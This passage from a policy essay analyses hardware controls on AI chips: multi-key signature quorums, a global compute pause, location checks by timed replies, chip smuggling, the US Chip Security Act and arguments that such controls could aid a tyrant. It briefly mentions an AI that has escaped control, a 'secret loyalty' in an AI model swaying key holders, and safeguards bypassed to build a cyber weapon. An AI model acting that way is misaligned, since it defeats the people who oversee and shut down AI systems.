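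The reason to require every party's consent is that a rule designed to serve one government's politics would then need its rivals' approval. But the approver least worried about AI would decide how cautious the whole system can be. Agreement would also be slow. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise compute limits quickly, since better algorithms make any fixed limit obsolete. That seems hard to do if every major power must agree first.

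The states could vote instead. Suppose there are seven votes and a new rule needs five. A state with one or two votes couldn't block anything, and the others could pass a rule that throttled a type of chip used mostly in that state. Major states would therefore demand at least three votes each, which would give each of them a veto anyway. But if a state were falling under a tyrant, its neighbours would want the power to outvote it. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if none of them knew who would end up in the minority.

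Expiry dates make the bargaining harder, because every chip stops if the approvers can't agree on new rules before the old ones lapse. Any approver could threaten a shutdown to get what it wants. In the worst case, an approver that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and switch off everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie would prevent this by letting a majority extend the existing rules. But after all the approvers had signed a stricter set of rules, a few of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for use in their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but it would also make hostage-taking easier again. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could make demands of the third. A possible technical fix is to keep each approver's private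 key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not issue two that conflict. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

The baseline ruleset of always-permitted computations would make losing a vote more bearable, because a state that disliked the new rules could fall back on it for most ordinary uses of AI. It would also prevent anyone from using the system to censor small models everywhere. The major powers would still probably refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. And unlike a bill of rights for people, the baseline would give a secret police force with a small cluster the same protection as an opposition newspaper.

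Another way to limit future abuse is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. The states could create one by making updates voluntary, because owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. Nobody could later add a requirement to report to the government. Aarne and Petrie imagine states choosing a ratchet after a serious AI accident. The states would forbid almost all large jobs on the new chips at first, then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. However, a ratchet stops anyone from adding a restriction when a new danger appears, or from forcing owners to install a security patch.

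*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the proposal, describes a softer way to press owners to update their chips' rules. Chips with current rules could refuse to work with chips with outdated rules, or refuse to send them the best models. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues were unsure that this would be enough to make owners update, and it would put little pressure on a ruler who already had the models.

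All of this assumes that the signature check has no backdoor, but the maker of the guarantee processor could build one in. People have speculated that the US National Security Agency did something similar by deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification. The device would lock if the two gave different answers, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. The casing could also consist of several nested enclosures from different makers. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate a rise in the security overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

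### Whether states would stay in

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would keep such an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and q the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing is worth nothing, and so is catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is then a bad bet as long as

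W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, a state should stay in unless its chance of winning is at least 74%. The authors think quick detection of cheating would keep the chance below that.

The result depends heavily on W, as they acknowledge. If winning is worth twice as much as the status quo (W = 2), the threshold falls to about 56%. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that are mostly satisfied with what they have and states that value every extra bit of territory and resources equally, for which W would be between 2 and 10. A ruler seeking domination belongs near the second group. At W = 5, breaking the agreement is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 22%. The model is therefore much less reassuring about the governments that the chips are supposed to restrain than about contented ones.

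Aarne and Petrie also have doubts about enforcing rules through chips at all. If an agreement relies only on verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, because its own chips are unrestricted. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that gets around them leaves the others still restricted, and it could veto any rule change that would free them. They therefore think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the dangers that motivated it. This is a serious concession, because the case for using chips to prevent tyranny depends on chips that won't run without consent, and verification only reports on what chips do.

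### A pause for everyone or for no one

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a simpler scheme. His philosophy, "d/acc", favours technologies that make defence easier and spread power out. He distrusts central control because he thinks the danger often comes from the centre. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, would try legal liability first. If convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

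Under Buterin's proposal, each industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that needed weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine in the world, so nobody could authorise one without authorising the rest. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to laptops.

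Buterin would apply the signature requirement to everyone mainly because of armies. He thinks militaries are the most likely to create a catastrophic AI, and governments exempt their own militaries from safety laws by default. A government that orders a shutdown by law can easily write in an exception, but not if the army's chips need the same three signatures as everybody else's. He dislikes export controls for similar reasons, since they assume that one's own side is trustworthy, and he would rather any necessary limits apply to everyone equally.

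The great strength of Buterin's design as a defence against tyranny is that no key holder can switch off the opposition's computers and leave the ministry's running. But because the key holders can't target the ministry either, stopping one dictator would mean stopping nearly all industrial AI, including whatever hospitals and banks had come to depend on, and the dictator would know how reluctant they were to do that. The threat of a shutdown is believable when the whole world is in danger, which is the case Buterin designed it for, but much less believable when only one country is.

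He calls the pause a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years, but he still likes the idea. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable reported that he had offered it as an alternative to US Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt construction of large AI data centres.

Aguirre's metered licences can be much more selective. In Keep the Future Human, he describes a "governor" that grants each user a little training or inference at a time and can turn a model off by granting no more. By default the governor would be the company that sells the chips. Aguirre adds in a footnote that the chip could instead require signatures from a set number out of several governors.

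The number of governors makes a large political difference. A single governor gives a chip company, or the government that regulates it, fine-grained control over every customer's chips through metering. Several governors could use metering to stop a particular ruler's AI without affecting anyone else's. They could also single out a newspaper, but several of them would have to agree. Aguirre accepts that compute limits at the national level would look a lot like nationalising computation, but he considers this far safer than letting governments merge with the leading AI companies and take over the most powerful AI.

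He also wants hard caps, initially 10^27 operations for the total computation behind any model's output and 10^20 operations per second for running it. The second figure is about 100,000 H100s by his rough estimate. The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence and are far too high to constrain a police state. He also does not expect anyone to impose them on a great power. China and the United States would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, because other countries have rarely stopped major powers from developing something they badly want. On this view, multi-party control binds only rulers whose countries agreed to it beforehand, so governments would have to install it while they were still willing and before anyone knew which of them would later regret it.

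### Letting more people have powerful AI

The locks could also make it safer to let AI spread widely. IFP argues that governments must currently choose between letting it spread, which allows criminals and authoritarian governments to misuse it, and restricting it tightly, which holds back innovation and entrenches the power of those who already have it.

The IFP essay compares AI to used cars before the odometer. Buyers were wary because they could not tell how far a car had been driven, and the market thrived once sellers could prove the mileage. Similarly, a chip that could prove what it was running, without revealing anything else, would let a seller export it to places now considered too risky. Software alone could in theory provide such proofs, but the essay describes current methods as extremely expensive for AI.

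Forethought describes exclusive access to the best AI as one route to a coup. If courts, opposition parties and neighbouring states had equally good AI, a plotter would lose much of that advantage. Key holders could also refuse to sign more easily if they did not depend on the plotter's country for their own AI.

But the essay doesn't propose giving buyers a share in setting the rules. If Washington alone decided what the exported chips could do, a buyer in Nairobi would have better AI than before but no more control over it. A future American president could tighten the conditions without asking anybody. Wider access supports the case for shared consent only if the agreement also protects that access, as the irrevocable sharing of models in the flexHEG proposal is meant to do.

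### How much protection several keys give

Some arithmetic helps to show what a quorum achieves. Suppose chips need signatures from any five of seven key holders to keep running. A would-be tyrant has a 20% chance of capturing each holder, whether by bribery, threats, hacking or persuasion, and capturing one doesn't change the odds of capturing another. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

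The chance of capturing exactly five of the seven is 21 × 0.2^5 × 0.8^2, or about 0.43%. Including the chance of capturing six or seven brings the total to about 0.5%. With a single key holder, the chance would be 20%, so the quorum cuts the tyrant's chances by a factor of about 40.

Suppose each holder also has a 20% chance of withholding a signature for a bad reason, such as blackmail, a diplomatic quarrel or a lost key. There is then about a 15% chance that three or more will withhold, which leaves at most four signatures and stops the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes an even worse case, in which someone destroys all the keys and disables the chips permanently. It proposes keeping encrypted backups in different places, though each backup is something else that could be stolen.

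The table shows how other arrangements compare. The last column adds a 10% chance of a single event that captures every holder at once.

| Quorum | Tyrant captures enough keys | Chips stop because holders withhold | Tyrant captures enough keys, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 49% | 11% |
| 1 of 7 | 79% | 0.001% | 81% |
| 4 of 7 | 3% | 3% | 13% |
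| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 15% | 10% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 79% | 10% |

Buterin's requirement of all three signatures is good at keeping a tyrant out, but on these numbers the world's AI would stop about half the time. Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite arrangement for operating licences, in which a signature from any one of several major states would be enough. Those states could then shut down someone's chips only if they all agreed, which would strongly protect dissidents, but also any dictator with the support of just one of those states.

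The proposal for changing rules does better because it requires more signatures to change the rules than to extend them. With seven holders, changing the rules takes all seven signatures, so a tyrant almost never manages it. Extending the existing rules takes four, so the chips stop only about 3% of the time. Both risks are lower than when five of the seven must sign. But at least one holder blocks a needed change 79% of the time, so loopholes stay open. A tyrant whose plans were already legal under the old rules would need only four holders to keep the chips running.

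The shared event affects the tyrant's chance much more than any of these choices. With five of seven, it raises that chance from 0.5% to slightly over 10%, almost all of it due to the event. Adding keys does not help. Seventy holders with a quorum of fifty would make separate captures practically impossible, but the total would still be 10%. Halving the chance of the shared event would cut the total to about 5%.

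Such events are easy to imagine. If a supreme court, a parliament and a central bank each held a key in the same capital, soldiers could collect all three in one night. A flaw in the signature algorithm could let an attacker forge every holder's signature without visiting anyone, which is one reason why the off-switch design mixes several algorithms and would ideally include some security blocks that use no cryptography. And if all seven holders took advice from the same AI model, a secret loyalty in that model could sway them together. (Critics add that holders may simply collude, an objection that belongs to the case against shared control.)

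So independence matters more than the number of keys. On these figures, a tyrant would get past three independent holders 0.8% of the time, but past seven who could all be compromised at once 10% of the time. The most independent holders would probably be in rival countries, with different laws, different equipment and nothing to gain from the same coup. But a government would be least willing to give these holders a key to its army's computers.

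## The case for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states

Countries that design and make the best chips can refuse to sell them to authoritarian governments without those governments' consent, whereas shared control works only if rival governments sign an agreement and keep to it. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022. Under this approach, the hardware only has to reveal when a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Supporters consider this the most practical hardware constraint because the export laws exist, an agency already enforces them, and most of the technology needs no new research.

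### Why democracies should stay ahead

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made its version of the argument in *2028* (May 2026). The paper begins with Forethought's worry that AI could let rulers do without other people's cooperation. Anthropic worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because it runs the largest authoritarian state and because China is the only country besides the US with well-funded labs near the frontier. The company cites Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance, and adds that China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

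Chinese labs have talent, data and plenty of cheap energy, but they are short of chips. Anthropic doubts that better methods can make up the difference, because labs need compute to run the experiments that produce those methods. A lead in chips therefore leads to a lead in methods, and the effect gets stronger as AI does more of the research. If the United States and its allies closed the remaining loopholes, Anthropic thinks they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study in which tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

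Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead would make AI development safer. Closely matched labs have a reason to skip precautions, and governments that fear falling behind have a reason not to require them. A lead would give labs time to take precautions and governments time to require them. Anthropic believes it would also improve the prospects for talks with China about AI safety.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls, since Chinese labs compete with it and some give their models away. In the paper, it also asks governments to stop "distillation", in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but one part of it looks weaker. Anthropic calls the export controls "incredibly successful", yet it puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It says Chinese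 labs kept up through loopholes and distillation. That is plausible, but it means the 12-to-24-month lead is a forecast about controls that nobody has yet tried.

In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper argues that the countries that host the world's data centres will decide who controls AI and what values it contains. It warns that if authoritarian powers pull ahead, they will gain tools for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They are also more likely to hide their failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident.

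Carnegie mainly proposes building data centres faster. Its financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre puts the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million, or 5.5% of the centre's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Carnegie therefore recommends quicker permits and grid connections, along with a coalition of democracies that would pool their energy, capital and supply chains. It says it wants to shift relative progress rather than speed up the build-out overall.

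Carnegie sells neither chips nor models, so it has less at stake than Anthropic, although the companies that build data centres would welcome most of what it recommends on permits. One of its results is awkward for its thesis. Of the ten countries in the model, the most attractive place to build is the United Arab Emirates, where hereditary monarchs rule. (The ranking measures financial returns and isn't advice to build there.)

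Democracies would change the ratio of their chips to China's as much by doubling their own supply as by halving China's. But only denying chips to China could reduce the compute its police can use against people there, because the police in Urumqi keep every chip they have when other countries build more. Anthropic's examples from Xinjiang show that they were already using AI for repression, though denial might limit how much worse the repression becomes.

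### How a reply can place a chip

A chip can help enforce an export ban by proving roughly where it is. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the round-trip time sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

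A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. In a one-millisecond exchange it can therefore travel at most about 100 km out and 100 km back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, then

distance from the server ≤ 100 km × t.

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km from the computer that contacted it. It may be much closer, since cables take indirect routes and routers add delay.

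A cheating owner can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. Suppose the server is in Singapore and someone has smuggled the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. No reply can arrive in under 26 milliseconds. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the server, could reply in as little as 3 milliseconds. If the reply took 10 milliseconds, the regulator would still know that the chip was outside mainland China.

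Slow replies are the difficulty. At 40 milliseconds the circle has a radius of 4,000 km and takes in Shanghai as well as nearly all of South-East Asia. The chip could be in Malaysia on a bad connection, or it could be in China. More servers help, because each one draws its own circle and the chip has to be where they overlap. Places near a border need very fast replies. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi could rule out China only if the answer came back within about 1.4 milliseconds. (Radio signals travel half as fast again as signals in fibre. A regulator worried about private radio links should allow 150 km per millisecond, which would still keep the 10-millisecond chip out of mainland China.)

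*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that software alone could verify the location of existing chips at relatively low cost. It suggests pairing this with a central register of chips. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake.

The response time is hard to fake, but the chip's identity is less secure because the server can verify only that the reply came from something holding the chip's private key. An owner who can extract the key could copy it to a cheap computer in Singapore, which would pass every test while the chip runs in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny physical differences instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100%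 accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

### How many chips get through, and what tracking would catch

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that, regretfully, he did believe smuggling was happening. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) cites both statements and argues that the company's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. In fiscal 2025 Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but less than 2% of its shipments by revenue went there. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. This is an ordinary practice, but it means regulators can't use the invoices to tell where the chips are.

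The estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is large compared with China's known supply, which by Epoch AI's figures was equivalent to about a million H100s at the end of 2025. If the smuggled chips were roughly as fast as an H100, they would increase that supply by nearly half. But the estimate is very uncertain, because prosecutors and journalists have exposed a little over ten schemes and researchers have to guess how much they missed. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether the hidden share is 50% or 90%. The true total would be twice what investigators have found if the share is 50%, and ten times as much if it is 90%.

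Smugglers use several routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study from the investigative non-profit C4ADS, traced purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million also reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In one American prosecution, described in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another.

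In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared possible remedies, including inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. To pass, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the timed replies described above passed. The others were all insufficiently secure, as would be expected if smugglers are willing to stage a warehouse.

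The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in these simulations. Even so, the researchers say timed replies have serious limitations, and they would keep inspectors to follow up on suspicious cases.

According to Feldgoise, tracking can make smuggling more expensive and produce leads for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the small Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. He thinks it is impossible to prevent all smuggling, and says nobody can know how much of it the extra cost would deter.

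A rough calculation shows why tracking provides leads rather than proof. Suppose companies export a million chips, smugglers divert 5% of them, and every diverted chip fails its check, producing 50,000 real alarms. If 2% of the other chips also fail because of repairs or bad connections, there are 19,000 false alarms, and roughly seven in ten alarms are real. If smugglers divert only 0.5%, there are 5,000 real alarms and about 20,000 false ones, so four in five are false. These percentages are invented, but the calculation suggests that tracking is most useful against large-scale smuggling and would help much less in finding a single modest cluster bought for one ruler's secret police.

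### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case (1)* (2026) reports that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

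The committee's text would require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip that leaves the United States or moves within or between foreign countries. The Commerce Department would choose which kinds to accept from options that include audits at the customer's site, regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed replies to a trusted server. The law could therefore take effect without requiring any chip to report its position.

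Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out a weakness in the first option. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. Rehman also objects that the deadlines have slipped since the first version:

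| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | If the Act became law in December 2026, using the March text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Duty to report diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Mandatory after the study | Optional, up to 2 years after the study | As late as December 2030 |

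These dates are deadlines, and Commerce could move faster. But the text had loosened again by June, when the sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment. In March, the final rule had to include a duty to report failed checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) makes this optional, with a final rule that "may include" the duty. Commerce could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they burdened American companies too heavily while unrestricted foreign chips flooded the market.

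The June text also states that the section does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofence" that disables a chip outside an approved area, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, supports the bill and claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the clause, which does not forbid Commerce from requiring them. The same passage also preserves all of the department's other enforcement powers.

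Without a kill switch, a chip that fails its check keeps working. A smuggler can leave the chip's messages unanswered, and BIS will learn that the chip is missing. That information might help convict a middleman in Malaysia or cut off a dishonest distributor, but the buyer in Shenzhen keeps the chip. The Act would therefore use hardware to detect breaches of the export ban and leave enforcement to agents and courts.

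The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a Newsroom America report that cites MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the remark. Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025, lends his account some support because it could tell customers which country their chips are in. Nvidia hasn't said whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

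Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would resemble the operating licences described earlier and might make a smuggled chip useless to its new owner.

The tracking software could also be a security weakness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the same chips go into sensitive systems in the US and allied countries, so an attacker who broke the mechanism could locate those systems or even disable them. The risk depends on the design. Signing a random number reveals little, but a mechanism that could change how a chip functions would be a much more attractive target.

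Much like IFP, supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reply that reliable checks would let the US export more chips without more smuggling, so fewer buyers would turn to Chinese alternatives. The June text partly adopts this idea by asking Commerce whether it could relax export rules for chips with the mechanisms.

The bill's prospects improved sharply in December 2026, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December, and the House could vote within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new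 requirements for businesses to track their chips. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips.

### Compute that no tracker would flag

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can rent one. It can send its data to a cloud provider in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. Every timed reply from that data centre would correctly show that the chips were in Malaysia. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. The defence bill's licences for remote access are meant to close this gap, but to enforce them officials would have to know who the customer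 really is, and they can't learn that from the chip.

Timed replies do not affect distillation either, since a lab can collect another model's answers over the internet. If distillation accounts for as much of the Chinese labs' progress as Anthropic believes, a perfect system for tracking chips would still leave one of their two main shortcuts open.

The US government also approves some chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. It let Nvidia sell the H20, a chip weakened to comply with export rules, for a 15% share. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25%. This income gives the government a reason to let the exports continue. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's drive to make its own chips.

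Beijing seems to be holding up more of these chips than Washington is. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, with more memory. If Beijing released them all, China's known compute would rise by around 60% compared with the end of 2025, a larger increase than two years of smuggling may have produced. Tracking the chips would not affect the political decision about whether they reach Chinese data centres.

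China can also make its own chips, though estimates of its output seem at first to contradict each other. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, predicts that China will print millions of high-end dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) in 2026. It would use several hundred older lithography machines, which the export controls have not fully covered. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

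All three could be right. A die is not a finished product, because it also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Anthropic says China can't yet make at scale. Half of China's market may be a small fraction of the world's. And 4% of a gigantic number is still large. If Nvidia sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s in a year, Huawei's 4% would be 800,000, or eight times the larger of Barnett's figures for training a leading model. So Huawei's output might leave China far behind in a race with America and still give the Chinese state a great deal of compute for use at home. (How much repression actually requires is a separate question.)

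People also disagree about whether denying China advanced chips speeds up its efforts to make its own. Anthropic sees little evidence that the controls have created a serious rival, and notes that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before them. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may have accelerated it, and the CSIS paper argues that they did. The chip measures in the defence bill include the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. In the long term, this could limit China's access to advanced chips more than tracking would, because American tracking systems would not cover chips made by Huawei.

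### The H20 and Beijing's suspicions

American calls to track chips have already affected how China treats Nvidia's products. In July 2025, as Washington prepared to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. It pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and to claims that the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, kill switches or spyware.

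Both sides had an interest in their claims. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare encourages them to. Nvidia wants to sell in China and avoid new obligations in America. A buyer can't easily check either side's claims and has to trust whoever signs the chip's firmware.

The Chip Security Act would make this worse from China's point of view. It covers chips exported to any foreign country, which on its face includes the H200s that Washington allows China to buy. Chinese companies could have machines that must regularly respond to servers their own government doesn't control. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections when Congress moved to put the three measures into the defence bill.

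Some people who want to deny China advanced chips may be glad if Beijing refuses American chips on its own. But those who want several powers to hold keys to the same hardware have more to lose, because their plans depend on China accepting chips with the kind of mechanism it accused Nvidia of hiding.

### Whose misuse denial leaves alone

The restrictions also depend more on rivalry with the United States than on how authoritarian a state is. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker of legislation, one licensing bill treats China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro as countries of concern. The United Arab Emirates is not on the list. An autocrat who stays friendly with Washington can therefore expect to keep buying chips, and a location check would confirm that they had reached their intended destination.

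The bigger gap is that Huizenga's June text does not apply to chips inside the United States, which had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Carnegie. Anthropic wants democratically elected governments to be responsible for the most capable systems, which is reasonable as long as those governments remain democratic. If one of them did not, success in keeping chips from authoritarian states would make matters worse for everyone else. A US president with 11 times China's compute who wanted to replace disobedient officers with AI would face no foreign rival of similar strength.

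## The case that control over chips would itself help a tyrant

The mechanisms described so far would let somebody see, limit or stop what other people do with AI chips. Critics argue that a tyrant would gain more from holding this power than the constraints could take away. Their concern applies even if today's officials mean well, because the chips and their locks would remain after those officials leave. A decent government could build the system and then lose an election to someone who would abuse it.

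### What the controller gains

Aguirre compares compute with enriched uranium, but compute has far more uses. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the enrichment plants and ignore people who only use the electricity. AI chips do thousands of things, and a chip has no way to distinguish the dangerous ones. A government that wants to stop only the dangerous jobs therefore has to look at the harmless ones too, or settle for crude limits such as a cap on the size of clusters.

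The stricter the controls are, and the more everyone needs the chips, the more power the controller has. A rule that sellers must know who their customers are gives a government little power to abuse. But suppose that in ten years hospitals, banks, newspapers and political parties all run on AI, and that their chips need a new licence every week. A president could then silence a newspaper by letting its licence lapse, without needing the police or a willing judge. An opposition party that objected would have to worry about losing its own licence. If nobody could then remove the president, the controls would have caused an irreversible disaster, even though they were adopted to prevent a different one.

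Forethought's worry about obedient AI also applies to the constraints themselves. At present, switching off an AI system takes the cooperation of many people. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped control. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost grid power.

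Colgan and colleagues treat the obstacles to shutting off an AI as a weakness, which is right if the AI is dangerous. But those obstacles would also slow down a president who wanted to shut off an opponent's AI, because judges, utility managers and technicians would all have a chance to refuse. An off-switch inside the chip would bypass most of them.

For most of the world, the government controlling the chips would also be a foreign one. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (Vipra, 2024) points out that all the most advanced AI chips use American technology somewhere in their production. The US government could therefore make on-chip controls a condition of export and impose them on everyone without negotiating. A university in São Paulo would then own chips that American officials could monitor or shut down, and Brazilians could not vote those officials out.

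Vipra expects "function creep", in which a tool spreads beyond the purpose that justified it. Police, for example, introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. With chips, a government could start by blocking dangerous training runs and later hold back companies it disliked. Other countries would also have no way to check that the United States was not making unmonitored chips for itself, or keeping a private backdoor into everyone else's. Vipra doubts that hardware can create trust between rivals, since scholars of international relations have found that states need some trust before they will sign an agreement.

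The most damaging part of the argument is that the controls could miss the states that Washington most wants to restrain. Countries that fear American controls have a strong reason to build their own chips, as China is doing. The controls would still remain in the chips of everyone who could not build an alternative. Vipra concludes that lawmakers and civil society have to stop the controls before anyone installs them, because dissident programmers can't make their own advanced chips the way they once wrote their own software.

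Vipra wrote about controls the United States would impose alone. If several rival powers each held a key, the United States could not do most of this by itself, though Brazil or Kenya would probably have no key in either case. The evidence was also fairly thin in 2024. No government had yet switched off a leading AI model for the rest of the world, so Vipra had to rely on analogies with facial recognition and the digital locks on films and music.

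### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (Spectator Australia, 2026) described a researcher in London, a developer in Tokyo and a whole company in Berlin losing access at once.

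The government said a trusted partner had shown how to get past a model's safeguards and use the model to make a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators and present in competing models. Outsiders could not easily judge between them, because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it, and no independent body had a standard for deciding how dangerous such a weakness was.

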